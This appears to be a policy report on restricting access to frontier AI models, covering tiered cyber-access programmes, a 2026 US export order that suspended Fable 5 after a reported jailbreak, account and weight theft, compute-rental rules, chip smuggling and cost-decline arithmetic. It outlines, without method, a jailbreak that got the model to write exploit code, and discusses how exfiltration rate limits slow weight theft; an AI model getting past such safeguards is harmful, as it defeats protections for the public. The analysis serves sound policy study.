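On June 9, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use, together with Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Only Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5 at first. In more than 95 percent of sessions, Fable 5 customers, such as a bookkeeping firm in Accra, get effectively the same performance as those partners, but they can't get help with hacking or advanced biology. Because the two models differ only in their safeguards, anyone who found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 would have much of Mythos 5's capability.

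In October Anthropic opened its restricted models to applicants under the published rules of its *Cyber Verification Program*, and moved the Glasswing members into the highest of three tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | What applicants must show | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business registration, a description of their security work, secure logins | None by default | Two days |
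| Red Team Access | Organisations | Also evidence of professional testing work, and background checks on staff | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems, such as power grids | Also authority to test such systems, and work that the tier below still blocks | 25 | None |

A small hospital can get the lowest tier with just a paid plan and the right paperwork. A small company that tests other firms' defences must either hold an industry accreditation or similar proof, or have been in business for a year, employ two certified testers and show evidence of recent work. A company can't get approval if its customers would be able to prompt the model directly. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every Specialized Access application, so a foreign team that wants this access to test its own country's power grid must satisfy both.

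### The cut-off of June 2026

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to set up a voluntary system for developers to show the government powerful new models up to 30 days before release, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

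In a letter Anthropic received on June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

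Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer, including Americans. Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", LBC reported. Older models such as Opus 4.8 kept working.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would comply, but it objected to recalling a widely used product over one narrow jailbreak. It later reported that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report, including Anthropic's own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's line of open-weight models. If that is right, the order kept foreigners from using Fable 5 for something they could do with a weaker model.

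Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government has published no evidence against it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. He named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments, according to S&P Global (2026). But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the later safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

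Access came back in stages. On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Fable 5 was still restricted. The list included more than 100 companies and institutions, according to *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post.

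Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. It had been on sale for three days before becoming unavailable for 19. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune reported. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. The company also promised to expand the government's early access to future models. When Fable 5 returned to the public, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over when its foreign Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5.

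OpenAI avoided a formal order by cooperating. On June 26, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company objected to this becoming "the long-term default", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Most customers waited about two weeks for the general release, scheduled for July 9 (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026).

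Customers usually bear the cost of such interruptions. Solicitors Journal notes that many suppliers reserve the right to suspend service when the law requires it, and that their standard terms often excuse them from supplying during a government order while the customer keeps paying. Customers with large enough contracts can negotiate better terms, but most smaller actors don't have contracts of that size.

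### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence for some activity. Commerce has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026). The June letter, however, applied to every foreigner in the world.

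He relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets Commerce require a licence when an export might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using these provisions to restrict all foreigners regardless of country.

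It is also doubtful that letting a foreigner question a model and read its answers counts as an export. Under the rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it, but a Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights or code. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce's export bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules if no underlying technology was transferred. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the bureau lacks that power now.

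Commerce's best argument may be that distillation lets some of a model's ability leave the country without its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies by comparing distillation to reconstructing the source code of ordinary software. The rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The comparison is a good guide to the existing rules but less help in deciding what they should be, because distillation has proved practical on a large scale.

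Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. But Kessler has not given up the power. He told the House committee that other departments had not needed to review the letter, and that AI companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

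### Stolen accounts and stolen weights

Someone refused by a host may still get in through another person's account. Thieves can take over an account by stealing a password or an API key, the string of characters that lets a program use the service. Ordinary criminals already do this to every kind of online business. Resellers gather many accounts and sell access through them, so the host sees the reseller but not the buyer. The distillation campaigns involved more than 16 million exchanges, which shows how much use can pass through false accounts before a host stops it. Restricted models are targets too. VKTR reported that an unauthorised group had gained access to Anthropic's most dangerous model days after its launch.

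A stolen ordinary account gives the thief only the filtered model, so developers protect the accounts of vetted users more strictly. Anthropic requires members of its cyber program who use API keys to replace them at least every seven days, and members of its two higher tiers must use phishing-resistant logins. If an organisation in those tiers exceeds its user limit on Anthropic's developer platform, all its users lose the special access until it is back within the limit. OpenAI accepts requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved internet addresses, and forbids Daybreak customers from reselling their access. These measures shorten the useful life of a stolen key, but do little about an approved employee who misuses their own key.

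Theft of the weights would be far worse for a supplier, because none of these checks would apply to the copy, but it is also far harder. Developers limit which employees can reach the weights, and Anthropic said in 2025 that it also restricts how fast data can leave its systems. At an illustrative limit of 10 megabytes per second, copying 1,400 GB, the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro at 4 bits per parameter, would take about 39 hours, which gives the security team time to notice. Anthropic designed those defences against criminal groups and most other attackers, but did not claim they would stop a state that specifically targeted the company.

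A thief may now be able to run a stolen frontier model without the resources of a large corporation or a state, although Solicitors Journal argues otherwise. Three rented servers are enough to run Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the leading closed models may not be very much larger, though their makers don't publish the sizes. Stealing a model probably takes a state or a well-placed insider, but a state that had the file could give it to a group it sponsors, which might then be able to run it.

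### The dispute over tiers

The security case for tiers is that they give defenders the head start AISI described. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. The Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first two months. When the maintainers of a widely used program fix such a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including hospitals that had no chance of joining Glasswing. But Anthropic acknowledges that checking, reporting and fixing flaws is now slower than finding them. A fix in shared software also doesn't help a ministry whose weak point is its own custom software.

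RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiered access, for example to vet experts and control where they use a model. It questions who sets the tiers, what published criteria they use, and what a refused applicant can do. These questions were hard to answer in June because Anthropic kept most of its list secret and the executive order left the threshold for government previews classified. RUSI contrasts this secrecy with the EU's AI Act, which states publicly when regulators may demand access to a model.

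Anthropic's October rules meet part of the objection. They list the evidence an applicant needs and let a refused applicant try again after seven days. But the company can withdraw access at its sole discretion, and the rules provide no appeal outside the company. OpenAI's criteria are vaguer. One is the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which a large security firm can demonstrate more easily than a town's water company can.

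RUSI also warns that American gatekeeping shuts out other countries and pushes them towards building their own models or using Chinese open-weight ones. The June episode supports this, since the first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were American. Foreigners lost only the newest models, for less than three weeks, and could use Opus 4.8 in the meantime, so the bookkeeper in Accra had little reason to worry. A foreign government deciding whether to build an emergency service on an American model has more reason, because the cut-off came without warning and took effect the same evening.

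RUSI considers capture the most serious danger, in which the government comes to shape what a company offers and to whom. Each developer bargains with Washington alone, and being a trusted partner can bring it contracts and an advantage over rivals. Anthropic proposes as a remedy a common scale for judging jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's discovery would have scored low on the first measure, and Commerce would have found a worldwide ban harder to justify. But the companies writing the scale are all suppliers or already have access, and Anthropic has invited other industry partners and model providers to join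 them.

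## How much computing power can a small actor rent or buy?

In October 2026, a server with eight H100 chips, enough to run the open-weight model GLM-5.2, rented for about $22 to $28 an hour, so a small group can easily afford to run a strong model. Training a competitive one takes hundreds or thousands of chips for months, which costs millions of dollars. Since November 19, a supplier outside the United States may also need a US licence to provide that much computing power to a company from China, Russia or another country under an American arms embargo.

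### Who sells compute, and for how much

The large general-purpose clouds, such as Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's, charge the most. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found in May that they listed the same GPU (graphics processing unit, the most common kind of AI chip) at three to six times the lowest price at specialist firms. Spheron, which rents out chips itself, gave a range of $2.20 to $12.29 an hour for an H100 in July in its guide *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026). Part of the difference pays for storage, databases and other services that large companies want from the same supplier.

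Specialist clouds, or "neoclouds", such as CoreWeave and Nebius, mainly rent out AI chips. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that renting an H100 chip cost $2.74 an hour in actual neocloud deals in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Small customers probably pay closer to the advertised price, because they have little bargaining power.

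Newer chips are faster but currently poor value for a buyer on a tight budget. Nvidia's B200 has 2.3 times the rated computing power of an H100 but cost about 3.5 times as much to rent, based on the $9.52 an hour given in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The comparison is rough because the two prices come from different weeks and different measures.

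Rents have also gone up, by 35 percent for H100 chips and 160 percent for H200s from the start of 2026, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, compared finding a cluster during the shortage to buying drugs. A university that needs 64 chips for a month has to compete with developers that sign multi-year contracts.

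Resellers and marketplaces rent out computing capacity that belongs to someone else. They help small customers by splitting large blocks into smaller ones, but the owner of the chips may know who the reseller is but not who the customers are.

Buying makes sense for steady use. Spheron found single H100 cards on sale for $25,000 to $35,000. A $30,000 card costs the same as 15 months of continuous rental at $2.74 an hour, and the buyer also has to pay for the server, electricity and repairs.

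The size of an order mostly determines how closely a supplier checks the customer. A specialist cloud will often rent a few chips to anyone with a working payment card. Large clouds usually make new customers apply before they can use more than a few AI chips. A cluster of several hundred chips requires a contract, and the supplier will want to know who is paying. These checks protect the supplier against fraud and bad debts. American firms must refuse customers on sanctions lists, but this works only if customers give their real names. US export law also requires chip sellers to check the buyer and the destination.

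### The rule of November 2026

Since 2023, US rules have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country "for" a company headquartered in China. It was unclear whether this covered chips whose computing time was rented to such a company. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that providing computing capacity, like providing cloud software, was outside its rules. Data centers in Southeast Asia installed large numbers of chips and sold the computing time to Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

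*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a BIS rule in force since November 19, is meant to stop this. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, but the public can comment until January 19, 2027. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data center outside the United States if the sender knows that the center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to certain companies. TPP, or total processing performance, is the US measure of a chip's computing power, and aggregate TPP is the total for all the chips involved.

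These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also Haiti, Cambodia, Lebanon and South Sudan. The rule also covers customers from elsewhere that train models for these companies or supply models to them.

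An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing chips among "linked data centers", which share work and data over a network as if they were one, because BIS adds up their compute. Centers with no such link count separately. Separate counting matters little for training, which needs fast connections between chips, but a company that only wants to run finished models can use many unconnected sites.

A chip seller has to check both the data center and its customers. The seller must obtain the data center's records on those customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data center refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

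The duty continues after the chips are delivered. If a data center in Kenya buys 2,000 H100s for local banks and two years later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer. The data center then needs a licence, even if it didn't import the chips itself. Data centers that already had such customers when the rule took effect have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts compute used only for systems that rank or recommend products and content, if the supplier files a report.

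A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need licences, except for deals among approved organisations. BIS approved the Emirati government and certain companies in July.

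For lawful small actors, this may be the most important part of the rule. A Brazilian university that wants to import a single H100 server now needs a licence, while Amazon can bring thousands of the same chips into Brazil and rent them to the university without one. A Brazilian cloud company that competes with Amazon also needs a licence to import the chips. The rule favours renting from American firms over owning chips, even for buyers with no connection to China.

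The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce from that May. The earlier rule sorted countries into three tiers and would have required licences for chips almost everywhere, with exemptions for close allies and small orders. One exemption let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s. The new limit is less than half that, but it applies only to customers from the listed countries and caps the compute they can use at any one time.

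The old rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, also controlled the export of the weights of certain advanced closed models. That control is now gone too. An American developer no longer faces a general licence requirement when it places its weights on a server in an allied country, although Commerce can still send it a private letter like the one Anthropic received in June.

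### What 12 million TPP can do

TPP is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, times the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. Dividing the limit by the exact figure gives the number of chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

A cluster of 758 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers, would exceed the limit. National Law Review calculates that 334 B200s or five racks of Nvidia's GB200 system would also exceed it. The 758 H100s draw about three-quarters of a megawatt before cooling. Earlier BIS guidance, from May 2025, had directed exporters' attention to data centers of more than 10 megawatts.

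Chips in training spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40 percent of rated speed is a reasonable assumption. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, and in that time the chips perform

758 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

This is about a quarter of the 10^25 operations of training compute above which the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The same cluster would need almost 13 months to reach that threshold.

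Engineers estimate the number of operations needed for training as six times the number of parameters used per token, times the number of tokens. By that formula, 2.3 × 10^24 operations will train a model that uses 30 billion parameters per token on 13 trillion tokens. The table applies the same assumptions to other clusters, at $2.74 per chip-hour.

| H100s | Rent for 90 days | Share of the US limit | Operations in 90 days | A model it could train |
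|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $47,000 | 1% | 2.5 × 10^22 | 1 billion parameters, 4 trillion tokens |
| 64 | $380,000 | 8% | 2.0 × 10^23 | 7 billion parameters, 4.7 trillion tokens |
| 758 | $4.5 million | 100% | 2.3 × 10^24 | 30 billion parameters per token, 13 trillion tokens |
| 10,000 | $59 million | 13 times the limit | 3.1 × 10^25 | 100 billion parameters per token, 51 trillion tokens |

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 illustrates what the limit means for a serious developer. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 5.9 × 10^24 operations, which 758 H100s could perform in about seven and a half months. But final training runs accounted for only 12 to 23 percent of the research compute at Z.ai and MiniMax. If Moonshot's share was similar, the whole project, including experiments, would take those chips roughly three to five years. A developer confined to the limit would fall far behind, though in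 practice it could add chips in China and at unlinked centers abroad.

Running a model takes much less compute than training one, about two operations per token for each parameter used. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion parameters per token. Inference uses chips less efficiently than training does. At an assumed 10 percent of their rated speed, the 758 chips could process about 31 billion tokens a day. If a typical user's questions, documents and answers total 20,000 tokens a day, that is enough for about 1.5 million people, or fewer if most of them log on at the same hours. AI agents use tokens much faster. The same chips would support only about 300 attempts a day at one of the simulated company networks in AISI's hacking tests, at 100 million tokens per attempt.

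The rule therefore covers large developers from the listed countries, especially Chinese ones, that rent chips outside the United States. It does not cover a small group, whatever its country, that runs or adapts a downloaded model on one or two servers, because that uses only 1 or 2 percent of the limit. It also does not limit how much customers from unlisted countries can rent, unless they work on models for a company from a listed country. An extortion gang with a front company in an unlisted country could in theory rent 5,000 chips without triggering the rule. Sanctions and criminal law would still apply to the gang, but authorities could enforce them only if somebody identified it.

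The rule also doesn't cover compute in American data centers, as National Law Review points out, because chips that stay in the United States have not been exported. It therefore applies to a Chinese company that rents 2,000 H100s in Malaysia, but not if the company rents them in Texas.

### Know-your-customer checks for clouds

The idea of checking who rents compute is older and broader than the November rule. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim set it out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), based on banks' checks against money laundering. Cloud providers would have to identify customers whose use exceeded a threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. The threshold would change with the technology so that it covered frontier developers but not ordinary customers. Egan and Heim saw an advantage over controls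 on chip sales, because cloud providers can limit a customer's compute precisely and cut it off at any time.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who were training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement was based on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

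Customer checks then returned as a condition of chip sales. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing license applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), the Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers to keep banned parties from using the chips remotely. The November rule extends the same approach to data centers in other countries.

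Egan and Heim's scheme would have applied to customers of any nationality who used computing power on a frontier scale. The November rule requires data centers to ask mainly about customers' headquarters and ownership. These details are easier to verify than a customer's intentions, and they fit the government's concern with China, but the rule does little about dangerous customers from elsewhere.

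In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over remote access. Mint reported on November 17 that the Senate had not passed it, and it will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027 unless the Senate acts first. The AI Overwatch Act may pass sooner. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach that act to the yearly defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, such as the B200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and it contains its own provisions against remote access by Chinese AI firms.

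### Smuggled chips

A company barred from importing chips can also try to get them through intermediaries. Typically, a firm in a third country declares itself the final user, then sends the servers on. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide mostly because outsiders can observe so little of the smuggling.

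Prosecuted cases have involved much smaller amounts. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, perhaps 5,000 chips. Also in 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million.

The largest case under investigation concerns Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that put the company's deals with Nvidia at $12 billion and suggest that some of the chips may have gone to China. Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Commerce did not add Megaspeed and six other Southeast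 Asian companies to its export blacklist, the Entity List, until November 23, 2026.

Rental offers inside China are evidence that many chips got past US export controls. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reported in October that a provider in east China was offering 128 H100 servers. The listed prices imply eight chips per server, or 1,024 chips in total, a third more than the new US limit for a foreign data center. The rate was 14.58 yuan (about $2) per chip-hour, below the American price, but the contract was for five years and long contracts are cheaper. The United States has restricted H100 sales to China since 2022, so most of these chips probably arrived without a licence.

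Lau and colleagues cite licensing records showing that the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, six times the think tank's middle estimate for a year's smuggling. None of the approved chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped selling H200s to China.

Fines may be too low to deter a smuggler who expects not to be caught. In February 2026 Applied Materials, a maker of chipmaking equipment, paid $252 million for illegal exports worth $126 million, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). That was the legal maximum, twice the value of the goods. At that rate, for a smuggler with a 20 percent profit margin, the expected fine exceeds the profit only if the chance of being caught is above about one in ten. Individuals also risk prison, which probably worries them more.

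Smuggling matters most to firms and states that want thousands of chips. A small group in a country without restrictions can buy a server. A group in an embargoed country can usually rent computing power abroad under another name more easily than it can smuggle chips in.

### Objections from industry, and the replies

WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the legal power to impose all of this. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed a new law. Its position is easier to defend where it licenses the chips, which clearly fall under export law, and treats a new use as a transfer of them. Its position is weaker where the rule in effect makes an operator get permission to provide a service with hardware the operator has owned for years.

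Lawyers object even more to BIS's claim that some past deals were already illegal. BIS now says its 2023 rule covered data centers where a company from a listed country used more than half of the compute, and it urges violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deals contestable. A company that relied on the earlier advice about computing services has a fair complaint. Nvidia has indicated that it won't sell to customers who rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report cited by Mint.

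WilmerHale also considers the limit notably low. It is low for a commercial cloud, since one large customer can easily use 758 chips just to run a chatbot. But the same chips can train a substantial model, and a data center can't readily tell the two uses apart without looking into the customer's work. A higher limit would interfere less with ordinary business but leave more room for training. BIS reviews licence applications under this limit case by case, which could separate ordinary business from training, but only if it decides quickly.

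The paperwork will burden small operators most. Katten advises data centers to screen customers' owners, get statements from customers about how they will use the compute, forbid resale in contracts and track each customer group's total compute across sites. A large American cloud provider already employs people to do this. A data center in Kenya with 1,000 chips may find it cheaper to turn away anyone with a Chinese shareholder, including local firms that the rule was not meant to affect.

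The industry's objections to tracking chips are now somewhat weaker. An industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. But Eastland reports that on November 30, with Congress about to require location tracking or a similar check on exported chips through the Chip Security Act, Nvidia announced that its neocloud customers outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are. Such software should make it harder to move a server secretly from Singapore to China. It won't identify a Chinese company that rents a server in Singapore, so the data center still has to find out who its customers are.

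## How long do restrictions hold as costs fall?

A control that makes a capability ten times as expensive for a recipient delays that recipient by roughly ten months to two years, judging by most recent estimates of how fast costs fall. The newest models keep getting more expensive to build, but matching any fixed level of performance keeps getting cheaper, so the recipient can eventually afford it even at the higher price.

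### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

Training a model to a given level of capability gets cheaper partly because chips improve. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by an average of 49 percent a year since 2023. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives almost the same rate for computing in general over the past six decades. The recent growth was uneven, as performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Customers who rent chips don't always benefit, since rents for older chips rose in 2026.

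Better software has a larger effect. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although it also includes better training data. They measure it by how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same performance. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models in which the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold reduction a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold.

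Other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates about sixtyfold.

The estimates differ partly because they cover different developers. For each level of performance, the MIRI post selects the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through them. This shows how fast the most efficient followers catch up, while the study of 231 models is closer to an average for the whole field. The followers' rate is more relevant to smaller actors, but sixtyfold is probably too high, because a model tuned to the tests looks more efficient than it is. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post thought sixtyfold was too high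 and threefold too low.

Distillation can also make followers' costs fall quickly. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 percent of its teacher model's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. The 3 percent excludes the compute used to train the teacher, so only a developer with access to a teacher can save this much.

Some improvements help large developers more than small ones. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in very small training runs, and 26 times less in runs 30 times larger. A developer with a small budget may therefore gain less than the headline rates imply. Epoch AI's article calls the evidence as a whole "pretty shoddy", so any single rate is best treated as an assumption.

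Running a model of fixed ability gets cheaper faster than training one. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score falls five- to tenfold a year. Better algorithms account for about threefold of that, and cheaper hardware and competition between suppliers account for the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites declines of nine- to 900-fold a year for particular tests and scores. Developers can also make a model cheaper to run by spending more on training, for example by training a small model for much longer than usual. Using ten to 100 times more training compute cuts inference compute roughly tenfold. The extra training is worth its cost to a company that answers billions of questions, and it benefits everyone who later uses the small model.

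But using the newest models is getting more expensive. *The Price of Progress* estimates that the cost of running frontier models on tests rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are larger and generate more text before they answer.

### The delay a control buys

Suppose a capability costs C today and the cost falls by a factor of g each year, so that after t years it costs C/g^t. A recipient with a budget of B can afford it after ln(C/B) / ln g years. If a control multiplies the recipient's cost by k, the wait becomes ln(kC/B) / ln g. The difference between the two is the delay:

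delay in years = ln k / ln g

With g = 3, a tenfold penalty delays access by 2.303 / 1.099 = 2.1 years. This delay doesn't depend on the recipient's budget, although a richer recipient gets the capability sooner with or without the penalty.

| Yearly fall in cost | Delay if the control doubles the cost | Delay if it multiplies the cost by 10 | Delay if it multiplies the cost by 100 | Cost in five years of what costs $100 million today |
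|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12 months | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | $3.1 million |
| 3-fold | 8 months | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | $0.4 million |
| 4.5-fold (software 3, hardware 1.5) | 6 months | 1.5 years | 3.1 years | $54,000 |
| 15-fold (software 10, hardware 1.5) | 3 months | 10 months | 1.7 years | $130 |

Making a control stricter has diminishing returns. Raising the penalty from tenfold to a hundredfold only doubles the delay. The last column also gives reason to doubt that the highest rates can last. If costs fell sixtyfold a year, a $100 million capability would cost 13 cents after five years, so that rate more likely describes short bursts of catching up.

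The right value of g depends on what the control limits. A control that makes chips more expensive loses its effect as both hardware and software improve. A limit on the number of operations, or on total chip performance as in the American rule of November 2026, loses its effect only as software improves, because a cheaper chip still counts fully toward the limit. A model at the threshold in China's draft export rules takes 10^26 operations to train. The 758 H100s that just exceed the American limit can perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. If software improves threefold a year, it will take 3.4 years before those chips can train an equally capable model in 90 days. If it improves tenfold a year, it will take 20 months.

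Controls on running models delay access for less time. If the price of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year, a control that raises the cost tenfold is offset in 12 to 17 months. These controls are also harder to enforce. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a government would have to monitor even small clusters of chips, because these can run a finished model.

The delay could be longer or shorter than the formula gives. The formula assumes that the recipient can overcome the control by paying more, but paying more doesn't help if a host refuses to serve it or a manufacturer refuses to sell to it. Such a ban lasts until the recipient finds a substitute, such as a smuggled chip or a weaker model, and k is then the extra cost of the substitute. Public release can end the delay at once. The best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so a group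 that would need two more years to train its own model may be able to download an equivalent much sooner. The formula is therefore most useful for capabilities that nobody publishes.

It also assumes that the recipient benefits from everyone else's progress. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training data in 2019, but published almost none of this information for GPT-4 in 2023. If a recipient's own costs fall only twofold a year because it can't learn the leaders' methods, a tenfold penalty lasts 3.3 years. The penalty is shorter-lived if the recipient's budget grows. If its costs fall threefold a year and it doubles its spending each year, the same penalty lasts 1.3 years. Some costs, such as researchers' salaries, may not fall at all.

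A government could instead try to slow the fall in costs. Barnett, who works at MIRI, describes an international agreement that would ban training above a compute threshold and restrict research that makes the threshold obsolete. If costs fell 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold, a tenfold penalty would last 5.7 years instead of 2.1. But Barnett acknowledges that the research restrictions would be hard to enforce, because researchers could move abroad and states might refuse to let inspectors into secret programs. Restrictions on human researchers would also be far less effective once AI systems could do the research. Slowing research might still be worthwhile, because governments can hardly undo a discovery once it has been made.

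### When there are too many buyers to police

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, assumes that actors compare the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, acquiring it becomes worthwhile for more actors. The authorities are prepared to tolerate only some of them, so the number they have to stop grows even if policy stays the same. The control fails when the authorities can no longer sustain the enforcement required.

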